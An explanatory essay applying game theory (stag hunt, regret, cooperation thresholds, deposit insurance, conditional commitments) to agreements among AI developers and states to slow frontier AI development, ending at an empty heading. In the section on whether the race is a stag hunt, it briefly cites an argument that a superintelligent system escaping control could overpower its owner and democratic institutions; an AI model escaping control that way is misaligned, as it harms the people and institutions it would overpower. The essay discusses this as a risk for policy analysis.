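# Safe fallback options in agreements on AI safety

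## What is a safe fallback in a safety agreement?

An agreement on AI safety commits companies or states to build AI more carefully than any of them would alone, for example by testing a new model for longer before releasing it or training the next one more slowly. A fallback is what the agreement, or a party's own plan, provides for if cooperation fails, either because others never join or because they join and then break their word. A fallback doesn't necessarily make cooperation more likely, because it gives a party less to fear from trusting the others but may also give it less reason to cooperate.

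Two leading developers ran into this problem in 2026. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic said it expected that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and systems existed to verify it. It thought one company could pause alone immediately, but that this would achieve much less because it "would change who the front-runner is". In September, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told his staff that the company might slow down in cooperation with others and that some rivals might not follow, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI considering slowing the development of AI* (2026), which relied on Bloomberg's sources. OpenAI declined to comment.

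People inside the companies describe the same bind. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow progress deliberately. They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Then, on 12 September, the heads of four rival laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, prompted these endorsements. But the only step it committed Anthropic to take alone was letting outside evaluators in. Limits on the rate of progress were to wait for coordination with others.

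### The stag hunt

In the simplest case, there are two developers, each of which would slow down if the other did but fears slowing down alone. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has a standard model for this, based on a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. A group of men sets out to catch a deer, which they can do only if every man stays at his post. If a hare ran past one of them, Rousseau had no doubt that the man would chase it "without scruple".

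Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, noted that the story leaves much open, such as what a hare is worth and how likely a faithful party is to get its deer, and reduced it to a game in which each of two hunters chooses stag or hare. Either hunter can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes both. A share of the stag is worth 4, a hare 3, and a failed solitary stag hunt 0. Skyrms also allowed a small variation in which hares are worth more to a hunter whose partner hunts stag, because he then has no competition for them. The table below shows one hunter's payoffs under that variation, and the other hunter faces the same table.

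| | The other hunts stag (cooperates) | The other hunts hare (plays safe) |
|---|---|---|
| **He hunts stag (cooperates)** | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| **He hunts hare (plays safe)** | T = 3 | P = 2 |

For the two developers, hunting stag means slowing down and hunting hare means continuing at full speed. Hunting hare is "safe" in the sense that it protects a developer from slowing down while the other does not. It may be much less safe for everyone else, who would have to live with whatever two racing companies build.

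Two of the four outcomes are stable. If both men hunt stag, either would drop from 4 to 3 by switching to hares, so neither switches. If both hunt hare, either would drop from 2 to 0 by hunting stag alone, so again neither switches. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium, and O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, explains that these outcomes tend to last because nobody wants to deviate. The hunters can get stuck with hares without being malicious or stupid. Both can prefer the stag, and each can know that the other prefers it, but they can still both hunt hare because neither is sure enough that the other will hunt stag.

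Hunting stag together is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives each hunter more than the other stable outcome, in which both hunt hare. Hunting hare is risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to hunt either. Against such a partner, hunting stag brings 4 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 2, while hunting hare brings 3 or 2, an average of 2.5. With these payoffs, a hunter who cares only about averages should hunt stag only if he thinks his partner is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Skyrms argues that rational players can reach the better outcome, but only with a measure of trust.

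The parties face strategic uncertainty, which means they don't know what the others will do. This differs from uncertainty about nature or technology, such as whether there are any deer in the forest or how dangerous a developer's next model will be. Better scouting or testing can settle those questions, but a hunter wouldn't learn from either whether his partner will still be at his post in an hour.

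Strategic uncertainty grows quickly with the number of parties. David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, whereas a thousand people hardly could, and Skyrms reads this as a stag hunt with many hunters. Suppose a developer has one rival and thinks it 80 per cent likely to slow down. That is above the two-thirds threshold, so the developer should slow down too. If it instead has three such rivals, acting independently, and the slowdown is worth something only if all of them join, the chance that all three do is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. This is below the threshold, so the developer should carry on at full speed, even though its opinion of each rival is the same.

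Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, and the difference between that game and a stag hunt matters for fallbacks. In the prisoner's dilemma as O'Connor sets it out, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, but someone who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only stable outcome. Even a player who was certain that the other would cooperate would defect, and no amount of reassurance would change that. Axios observes that a company that slows alone may lose badly, which is true in both games. The games differ in whether a company would still race if it knew that the other was slowing. Taken at face value, Anthropic's offer implies that it would not, which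 makes the game a stag hunt.

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. He supposes that after each round there is a 60 per cent chance of another. Players either always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then defect from then on. Two of these conditional cooperators can expect 7.5 each in total. A constant defector who meets a conditional cooperator can expect only 7, because both defect after the first round, and the conditional cooperator can expect 4. Two constant defectors can expect 5 each. These are stag hunt payoffs, so the prospect of meeting again can remove the temptation to cheat, but the players still need to trust each other.

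### Four kinds of fallback

Suppose two friends in the same office plan to resign and open a bakery that neither could run alone. This is a stag hunt too. If only one resigns, that friend has no job and no bakery, while the other still has a job and may even get the empty desk by the window. Four arrangements might each seem like a fallback.

Their employer could promise to take back either of them if the other pulls out. This promise is protection for the lone cooperator, which reduces the loss of a party that cooperated while others did not. In the table, it raises S and does not change the other entries.

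The employer could instead raise everybody's pay. This improves the outside option, which is what a party gets by not cooperating at all. A friend who stays gets the raise whether or not the other has left, so T and P both go up, but a friend who has already resigned gets nothing from it.

The friends could also agree that if either of them becomes unwilling to resign, they will both keep their jobs and run a market stall together on Saturdays. This kind of smaller agreement is a less demanding joint commitment that takes effect if the larger one fails. It adds a new choice to the table and leaves the existing numbers unchanged. The stall also needs two people, so the friends still face a problem of trust, though a smaller one.

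Finally, each friend might sign a resignation letter and give it to a third person, who will hand in both letters or neither. This is a conditional commitment, a promise that binds only if enough others make it or keep it. It need not change any payoff, and if the condition works, nobody cooperates alone. For it to work, the third person has to be able to see both letters. An AI developer's compliance is harder to check, since training runs, as Anthropic points out, are far easier to conceal than missile silos. The wording also matters, because if each friend promises to resign only once the other has done so, neither will resign.

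In practice one arrangement can combine several of these, but it still matters which ones it uses, because the hunters already had a safe option in the hare. "Adding a safe option" is therefore ambiguous until we specify who benefits from the option and when. If a hunter who waits for the stag alone receives one extra unit, S rises from 0 to 1 and nothing else changes. If anyone who hunts hare receives the extra unit instead, T rises to 4 and P to 3. Hunting hare then yields as much as a share of the stag even when the partner hunts stag, so neither hunter has a reason to hunt stag.

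A small change in wording can turn a fallback that protects a lone cooperator into one that also protects a deserter. Suppose two friends plan to quit their jobs and open a bakery together, and one friend's employer promises to take him back if his partner deserts him. That promise protects a lone cooperator. If the employer instead promises to take him back at any time and for any reason, he is also covered if he walks out of a working bakery in its second month, and his partner has to consider that before she resigns. One party's fallback therefore changes what the other can expect that party to do, at least when the other knows about the fallback.

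### Regret

"Low-regret" steps are a common recommendation in discussions of precaution. Here, a party's regret is the best payoff it could have had, given what the others actually did, minus the payoff it got.

In the original table, a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0 but could have had 2 by hunting hare, so his regret is 2. A hunter who hunts hare while his partner hunts stag gets 3 but could have had 4 by hunting stag too, so his regret is 1. If both hunt the same animal, neither has any regret. A hunter's largest possible regret is therefore 2 if he hunts stag and 1 if he hunts hare. A low-regret commitment is one whose largest possible regret, across everything the others might do, is small. What counts as small is a matter of judgement, so anyone who uses the term should state the figure they have in mind.

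Adding one unit to the lone stag hunter's payoff cuts his regret from 2 to 1, so hunting stag becomes no more regrettable than hunting hare. Adding the unit to the hare hunters' payoffs instead raises the lone stag hunter's regret from 2 to 3 and removes all regret from hunting hare.

However, low regret does not guarantee a good result. Two hunters who both catch hares get 2 each when they could have had 4 each, but neither has any regret, because neither could have done better by changing only his own choice. Similarly, a company could take only defensible, low-regret steps for years and never reach the agreement it would have preferred.

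### What it means for an agreement to succeed

Whether fallbacks help agreements succeed depends on what success means, and it could mean at least four things. The least demanding standard is that the parties conclude an agreement at all. The declarations of 12 September did not quite meet this standard, because four executives had endorsed a direction but had not signed a common text.

An agreement may also succeed by attracting the parties that matter, even if they are few. By Berkowitz's account, Amodei conceded that companies in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party allows. If they slowed down more than that, projects outside the agreement would pull ahead, no matter how many firms far behind the frontier had signed.

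The agreement also has to define what it requires, because a promise to "slow down" may demand a great deal or nothing. Anthropic says a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Finally, the parties have to keep the agreement, even in months when breaking it would benefit them. The day after the declarations, Berkowitz wondered whether the companies agreed on what "slow" means and whether they would follow through.

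These measures can conflict. Everyone can join an agreement that demands nothing, and nobody will break it, so high membership and perfect compliance may mean very little. Fallbacks make this problem worse. A generous right to leave might bring in a hesitant company that would otherwise have stayed out, but it might also let the company leave in the first month that staying became expensive. That fallback would count as a success if judged by membership, but might not if judged by conduct a year later.

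## When does a safe option help cooperation, and when does it hinder it?

Whether a fallback helps depends on how it changes two regrets, and a little algebra shows how. Suppose a party thinks the other will cooperate with probability p. If the party cooperates, it gets R with probability p and S otherwise, so on average it can expect pR + (1 − p)S. If it plays safe, it can expect pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperating is the better choice when the first of these is larger, and rearranging the terms turns that condition into

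p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S)

On the left, R − T is a party's regret if it plays safe while the other cooperates, or the regret of missed cooperation. On the right, P − S is the regret of cooperating alone. For the hunters these are 1 and 2. The two sides are equal when

p = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

This is the cooperation threshold, which equals the regret of cooperating alone divided by the sum of the two regrets. For the hunters it is 2 / (1 + 2), or two-thirds. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) gives the same formula for players who care only about their average payoff, and its example uses the same four payoffs. A player who dislikes risk needs more assurance than this.

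The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two regrets. If every payoff becomes ten times larger, both regrets do too, and the threshold stays the same. Persuading the parties that more is at stake therefore doesn't help cooperation by itself.

The basin of attraction of cooperation is one minus the threshold, here one-third. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) reports that people in laboratory experiments choose stag more often as the basin grows. However, *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) describes two games with the same threshold in which 64 and 81 per cent of people chose stag in the first round.

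The threshold also matters when the same parties meet repeatedly. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) considers two players who each act on a belief about the other and adjust it after seeing what the other did. If both start above the threshold, both hunt stag, which makes each more confident, and they keep hunting stag. If both start below it, each sees the other hunt hare and becomes warier. So a fallback that lowers the threshold from two-thirds to one-half would lead a pair who both start 60 per cent confident to hunt stag instead of hare, and one that raises it to five-sixths would lead a pair who both start 75 per cent confident to hunt hare instead of stag.

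### What each fallback does to the threshold

The table below applies several fallbacks to the hunters' payoffs. R is 4 in every row.

| Fallback | S | T | P | Regret of cooperating alone (P − S) | Regret of missed cooperation (R − T) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Protection for the lone cooperator (S rises by 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Better outside option (T and P rise by 0.5) | 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
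| Smaller agreement between those who fall back (P rises by 0.5) | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Floor for everyone if full cooperation fails (S, T and P rise by 0.5) | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Conditional commitment (S equals P) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Protecting the lone cooperator halves the regret of cooperating alone and leaves the other regret unchanged, which can be enough to change a decision. Here it lowers the threshold for slowing down from two-thirds to one-half. The developer that saw a 51 per cent chance of all three rivals slowing down was below the old threshold but is just above the new one, so it should now slow down, even though it trusts its rivals no more than before.

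A better outside option makes cooperation harder in two ways. A lone stag hunter gives up more by not hunting hare, and a successful stag hunt has less of an advantage over hunting hare. Each 0.3 increase in the payoff from hunting hare raises the threshold by 0.1, and the threshold reaches 1 when that payoff has risen by 1.

If the parties expect to make a smaller agreement whenever both fall back, that raises P, the payoff when both fall back. A party that cooperates alone then loses more, because it misses the smaller agreement as well as the larger one. But a party that falls back while the other cooperates gains nothing extra, because it has nobody to make the smaller agreement with. The threshold therefore rises only a little.

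A smaller agreement may still be worth having, because it improves the result when the larger one fails. Suppose the hunters either both get stag or both get hare, and have a 50 per cent chance of stag without the smaller agreement. They can then expect 3 each. With the smaller agreement, they can expect at least 3 each as long as the chance of stag is at least one-third. If they had started with a 90 per cent chance, it could fall only to about 87 per cent before they were worse off. So the case for a smaller agreement is strongest when the larger one probably won't happen.

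The floor is the most deceptive of these fallbacks because it seems to protect a hunter who cooperates alone, yet it leaves the hunters less likely to cooperate than if they had no fallback at all. It gives everyone half a unit whenever full cooperation fails. The lone cooperator would have received the same half-unit by playing safe, so the regret of cooperating alone is still 2. The deserter also gets the half-unit, which halves the regret of missed cooperation. To lower the threshold without changing R, a benefit has to be worth more to a party that cooperated alone than to the parties that did not cooperate.

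If a conditional commitment works perfectly, it lapses when the other party does not cooperate. Both then play safe, so S equals P. The committed party does no worse than if it had played safe anyway, so the threshold is zero. If the other party's commitment is also conditional, T falls to 2 as well, because a deserter has no lone cooperator to take advantage of.

### The cost of being exploited

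Much of this reasoning was already familiar in international relations. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) treated disarmament as a stag hunt in which every state would do best if all disarmed, but a state that disarmed alone would do worst. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe.

Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited, meaning a low S, drives this dilemma more strongly than anything else. A hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat that day may chase the hare even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A well-fed hunter can survive being let down. Similarly, a state that can survive a betrayal can wait to see what the other does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of one. Jervis mentions the Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought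 their country's margin of safety was large enough to keep it out of danger even if the Soviet Union took the lead.

However, Jervis thought it best if a state loses little when others cheat but loses a lot in the long run if cooperation breaks down altogether. In the hunters' terms, S should be high and P low. A state that would hardly suffer from a breakdown leaves others "with few hostages for its good behavior".

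Jervis's most surprising example concerns Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, where a white minority then held power. A proposed "safety net" would have guaranteed whites who left a fair payment for their property. Jervis argued that this would make them more likely to stay, even though it sounds like an incentive to leave. He assumed that they were all willing to stay if most of the others did. But in a mass exodus, each would want to be among the first to leave, because those who left late would get less for their property and have more trouble finding a country to take them in. The guarantee would let people wait with less risk.

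The Rhodesian guarantee was open to everyone who left, like the floor in the table, but Jervis expected it to help. People who left early could still get a reasonable price without it, so most of its value went to those who had stayed while others fled. A fallback that is open to everyone can protect the lone cooperator if it is worth little to anyone else.

A party can also protect the other side. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union built hardened missiles, which could survive an attack. A Soviet government that feared a first strike less would have less reason to strike first. But Jervis recognised that the other side may use its new safety as a shield for harmful actions. He also thought that states could cooperate more easily if they inspected each other and broke one large transaction into a series of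 small ones.

Cooperating in small steps can greatly lower the threshold given by the formula. Say the hunters replace one hunt with ten, each worth a tenth as much, and a trusting hunter switches to hares for good once his partner lets him down. If he meets a constant hare hunter, he loses only the first hunt and ends with 1.8, instead of the 2 he would have got by always hunting hares. If he meets another trusting hunter, he gets 4, while a constant hare hunter in his place would have got 2.1. The threshold is then 0.2 / (1.9 + 0.2), or about 10 per cent. It is this low only if betrayal is detected quickly. If it took five hunts to find out what the partner was doing, the threshold would be 40 per cent. Inspection can therefore partly substitute for a guarantee, because it limits how long anyone can cooperate alone without knowing it.

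### How slight uncertainty can select an outcome

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten wanted a rule for determining which stable outcome players would reach. They used risk dominance to measure which outcome is safer. It is calculated for each stable outcome by multiplying together what each player would lose by being the only one to switch. When both hunt stag, each would lose 1 by switching, so the product is 1. When both hunt hare, each would lose 2, so the product is 4. Hare has the larger product, so it is risk-dominant. In a game like this, with two players in the same position, hare is risk-dominant exactly when the cooperation threshold is above one-half.

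Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance where the two conflict, although they knew the justification was questionable, as van Damme and Carlsson (1993) point out in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*. Van Damme and Carlsson use a bet to show why one might doubt that players will simply go for the best outcome. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if that person declines. You would both do best by accepting, but you would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that the other person would accept. Van Damme and Carlsson believe many people would hesitate even if the two could talk beforehand.

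Van Damme and Carlsson also derived risk dominance from global games, in which each player has only a private, imprecise estimate of the payoffs. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), they proved that in games with two players and two choices, rational players end up at the risk-dominant outcome as the errors in their estimates shrink towards zero.

Suppose a share of the stag is worth 1 and a failed solitary hunt is worth 0. The value of hunting hare depends on how many hares there are, and each hunter makes his own estimate of that value. A hunter whose estimate is above 1 will hunt hare whatever his partner does. If a hunter's estimate is just below 1, his partner's is equally likely to be higher or lower than his, so there is roughly an even chance that it is above 1 and the partner will hunt hare. Hunting stag is then worth at most about one-half, while hunting hare is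 worth nearly 1, so he hunts hare too.

Both hunters can work this out, so each knows that the other will hunt hare at estimates slightly below 1. The same reasoning then leads a hunter with a slightly lower estimate to hunt hare, and so on down to one-half. Similar reasoning works upwards from low estimates. A hunter who thinks hares are worth less than nothing hunts stag whatever the other does, so a hunter whose estimate is just above zero has at least an even chance of company and hunts stag too, and so on up to one-half. Both therefore hunt stag when their estimates are below one-half and hare when they are above it. Two hunters who each estimate that hares are worth 0.7 will both hunt hare, although each knows that a share of the stag is worth more.

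If this is right, a fallback may have no effect until it moves the threshold past one-half, when it may change the outcome entirely. With the hunters' original payoffs, the threshold is two-thirds, so they would hunt hare. Guaranteeing a lone stag hunter slightly less than one unit would not change that, but guaranteeing slightly more than one unit would.

Cooperation is harder for larger groups. In van Damme and Carlsson's analysis of a stag hunt that needs every hunter, n hunters will give up the stag if hares are worth more than 1/n of a share. For ten hunters, that is a tenth of a share.

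The result depends on what kind of uncertainty the players face. In the argument above, both hunters are estimating the same thing, so each can infer something about his partner's estimate from his own. In Rousseau's story, a hare may run past one man and not another. Van Damme and Carlsson show that hunters can still cooperate if such independent temptations are rare enough. If each of ten hunters has a 5 per cent chance of meeting a hare, there is a 63 per cent chance that none of the other nine does. A hunter who has met no hare can then sensibly stay at his post, as long as going home is worth no more to him than 63 per cent of a share of the stag.

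Other work weakens the result further. In *Equilibrium selection in global games with strategic complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended it to any number of players and actions, but found that the outcome may then depend on fine details of the errors. In *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, Angeletos and Pavan (2013) found that several stable outcomes often return when the players' information comes from the game itself. Global games are therefore stronger evidence that small doubts can matter a great deal than that the tipping point in any real negotiation is exactly one-half.

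### A guarantee that nobody claims

Protecting a lone cooperator can cost nothing if the protection works. The best-known example is deposit insurance. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, modelled a bank that lets depositors withdraw their money at any time but invests it in projects that pay well only if nobody interrupts them.

Suppose 100 people deposit $1 each in a bank. The bank invests the money in projects that return $2 per dollar if they run to completion and $1 if the bank stops them early. It promises $1.20 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 people who need their money early withdraw it, the bank pays them $30, and the remaining $70 grows to $140, or about $1.87 for each of the 75 who waited. But if everyone withdraws early, the bank has only $100, enough to pay 83 people. The rest get nothing, and so would anyone who had waited.

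Patient depositors all waiting and all running are both stable outcomes, because each should do what she expects the others to do. She should join a run she expects even if the bank's projects are sound. If she thinks the others will either all wait or all run, she should wait only if she is at least 60 per cent confident that they will wait. Diamond and Dybvig observe that almost anything can shift these expectations, including a run at another bank.

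Government deposit insurance removes the reason to run on a bank. In their model, a depositor who doesn't need their money early does better by waiting, whatever the others do. When the number of people who do need their money early is predictable, the government never has to pay out, because depositors' belief that it would pay is enough to prevent a run.

This belief needs some basis. A private insurer has to hold reserves to make its promise credible, and these limit how much it can promise. A government can levy taxes instead, so Diamond and Dybvig thought it had a natural advantage in providing the insurance. The cover may also have to be generous, because partial protection lowers the threshold without removing it. Diamond and Dybvig noted that American deposits above the insured limit were still open to runs, and in an interview on the Olin Blog (2017), Dybvig said that complete deposit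 insurance is better.

The analogy has a weakness. Diamond and Dybvig note that insurance can influence how much risk a bank's managers take if outsiders can't fully see what they do with the money. They expected some form of insurance to still be desirable, but thought it would need to come with regulation. Similarly, an AI developer guaranteed against losses from slowing down might take less care to check that its rivals were slowing too.

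### When the temptation to desert is too strong

All of this assumes that R is greater than T. If T is greater, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, where reassurance alone achieves nothing.

In O'Connor's version, R is 2, S is 0, T is 3 and P is 1. Adding half a unit to the lone cooperator's payoff changes nothing, since 0.5 is still less than the 1 available from defecting. Adding 1.5 units makes it better to cooperate against a defector, for 1.5 instead of 1, but it is still better to defect against a cooperator, for 3 instead of 2. Each player wants to do the opposite of the other, which makes this a game of chicken. In each stable outcome where neither player randomises, one player cooperates and receives the compensation while the other defects.

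One developer slowing down may be better than none, but it isn't the agreement the parties wanted, and the prospect of it encourages each to hold out for the other to slow down. Jervis describes how a player in chicken tries to convince the other that it will stand firm, so that the other has to give way. He derives the game differently, by supposing that a complete breakdown becomes so bad that even being exploited is preferable, but the order of the payoffs is the same.

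Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma therefore requires reducing the gain from defecting or increasing the gain from cooperating. Whether compensation does this enough can depend on who pays it. If the defector has to pay the 1.5 units, a lone cooperator and a lone defector each get 1.5. Cooperating then yields 2 rather than 1.5 against a cooperator, and 1.5 rather than 1 against a defector, so it is better in both cases. If an outside sponsor paid the same amount, the game would only change to chicken.

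In a stag hunt, compensation from the deserter is also more effective than compensation from a sponsor. One unit from a sponsor lowers the hunters' threshold from two-thirds to one-half. One unit from the deserter lowers it to one-third, because it raises S to 1 and reduces T to 2. But a party that has just broken an agreement may be unwilling to pay. Each party could therefore leave a deposit with someone they both trust before they start.

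### Who pays, and who believes it

A sponsor's guarantee helps less if its holder doubts it. If a hunter thinks there is an even chance that the promised unit will arrive, the guarantee is worth half a unit to him, and his threshold falls only to 60 per cent. A guarantee also helps less if the other party does not know about it, because the holder may be persuaded to cooperate but the other party has no reason to expect this.

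A large guarantee can cost its sponsor less than a small one. The sponsor pays when exactly one of the two parties cooperates. If each cooperates half the time, independently of the other, that happens in half of all cases, so a guarantee of one unit costs 0.5 on average. Suppose a guarantee of two units leads each party to cooperate 95 per cent of the time. The sponsor then pays in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, at an average cost of 0.19. The expensive guarantees are those in the middle, which persuade some parties to cooperate but not enough of them.

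Some losses are difficult for anyone to insure. A government can insure bank deposits because depositors want money, which it can supply. But a state that cooperates alone may in the worst case lose its sovereignty, which Jervis calls the ultimate cost of being exploited. An AI developer that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier, and a later payment might not restore it. If nobody can convincingly offer to replace what a lone cooperator could lose, the parties have to prevent anyone from cooperating alone, or at least from doing so for long.

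### Promises that wait for each other

A conditional commitment keeps anyone from cooperating alone, needs no sponsor, and may work without being used. *On incremental deployability* (Avramopoulos, 2018) examines why repeated attempts to replace the Internet's core protocols have failed. A new protocol is hard to introduce when its early adopters gain nothing until others follow. Avramopoulos argues that the possibility of making a commitment can be enough to bring about a good outcome, even if no one commits to a particular choice.

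The danger is deadlock, as with the two friends who each wait for the other to resign first. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) examines a more sophisticated version of this problem, in which institutions can read each other's rules, as one company might read another's bylaws. One design cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof that the other institution will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit such an institution. But when two of them meet, each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and the other's decision depends on finding the same kind of proof about the first.

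When each institution's choice depends on what the other will do, the two do not always end up defecting. Critch and colleagues prove that some pairs of institution designs cooperate when one would expect them to defect, and that others do the reverse. These results require each institution to see the other's true operating rules in full, which rival companies or governments would rarely allow.

A simpler solution, credited to the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, is a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two identical programs then cooperate without having to predict each other. But the method is fragile, because any difference in the text leads to defection, even one that doesn't change what the program does. Human negotiators could do the equivalent by all signing the same document, with a clause that brings it into force for every party on the same day, so that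 no one has to go first.

The parties also have to decide what happens when they can't tell whether the others have complied. Critch and colleagues describe an institution that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Against an opponent that always defects, it finds no proof if it can search only proofs of up to ten characters, so it cooperates and loses. If it can search proofs of up to a billion characters, it finds one and defects. The opposite rule, to defect unless it can prove that the opponent will cooperate, avoids that loss, but the agreement can then fail because an inspection was inconclusive. Since inspectors of real agreements will sometimes reach no conclusion, this default is itself a fallback, and the drafters have to choose which party bears the risk.

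## Is the competition to build advanced AI a stag hunt?

Reassurance can persuade AI developers and governments to hold back only if the race between them is a stag hunt, with R greater than T. People who have studied the race disagree about whether it is one, mostly because they have different views of how much winning is worth and how likely the race is to end in disaster.

The case for calling the competition a stag hunt is that the winner would also suffer if it lost control of its system. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this argument about a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. Those who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this but argue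 that it makes racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expected the United States to gain such an advantage might attack American data centres first. A system that could overpower a foreign army could also overpower its owner if it escaped control, and the few people in charge of it could use it to overpower their own country's democratic institutions. Each state would therefore prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

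It is less clear how much trust cooperation requires. The payoff table in *The Manhattan Trap* seems to have two figures swapped, because it gives a lone cooperator more than a lone defector. Switching them back produces the game that the text describes, with R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and a cooperation threshold of only 11 per cent. In another of the paper's examples, cooperation requires far more trust. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States cares only about survival and regards Chinese dominance as being as bad as losing control, it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too.

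The argument against calling the competition a stag hunt is that the leader may gain a lasting commercial or military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, expects states that have superintelligence to hold "complete dominance over those who don't". If he is right, a state that knew its rival had stopped would have even more reason to continue, because it would be sure to win.

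Tan observes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are accelerating their investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. This behaviour would be expected in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt where each side expects the other to race, so it doesn't show which of the two they are in.

### How likely does disaster have to be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, offers a simple way to work out which game the parties are playing. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get a payoff of 0. If only one builds it, that side wins, and if both try, each has an even chance of winning. The winner may lose control of the system, which would be a disaster for both.

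Suppose winning safely is worth 10, losing to a rival that stays in control costs 10, and a disaster costs everyone 90. Let q be the chance that an unsafe win ends in disaster. A party that races while the other holds back can then expect

T = 10(1 − q) − 90q = 10 − 100q

R is 0, so it is greater than T when q is above 10 per cent. The table below shows what happens on either side of that point.

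| Chance of disaster (q) | R | T | P | S | Game | Cooperation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 12% | 0 | −2 | −10.8 | −19.6 | Stag hunt | 81% |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt | 44% |
| 50% | 0 | −40 | −45 | −50 | Stag hunt | 11% |

The crossing point depends on how bad a disaster is compared with how good winning is. It is 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad, and 50 per cent if the two are equal. One reader of the essay objected that the two might well be equal, since a winner could use vast resources for its own ends. The reader added that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives almost forever.

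Greater harm from losing to a rival raises the level of trust that a stag hunt requires, but it does not move the crossing point. If the harm is 30 instead of 10, a party that puts q at 20 per cent has to be 62 per cent sure that the other side will cooperate, instead of 44 per cent. Fear of a rival's victory can therefore prevent an agreement even when nobody would want to break it.

When the risk of disaster is very low, the parties may not want an agreement. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who develop safely throughout each have an expected payoff of 59. Two who develop unsafely each have an expected payoff of 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so they do better than the safe pair if the chance of disaster is below 13 per cent.

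### Two estimates, two games

Now suppose one developer puts q at 5 per cent and the other puts it at 20 per cent. The confident developer is in a prisoner's dilemma and the worried one is in a stag hunt, although the technology is the same. The worried developer would hold back if it thought its rival was at least 44 per cent likely to do the same. But if it knows its rival's estimate, it expects the rival to race, so it races too.

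A fallback may then suit only one of them. Suppose a sponsor promises 11 to any developer that holds back and loses to a rival, provided there is no disaster. The worried developer now does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. The confident developer still races, because if its rival holds back, it gets 5 by racing and 0 by holding back too. The worried developer therefore holds back, and the confident one wins the race.

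Making the winner share its prize works better. If the winner has to give the loser 6, the winner gains only 4 and the loser loses only 4. Both developers are then in a stag hunt, although the confident one must be 84 per cent sure that its rival will cooperate, and the worried one only 18 per cent. Test results that raised the confident developer's estimate above 10 per cent would also turn its game into a stag hunt.

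### What disaster costs the party that decides

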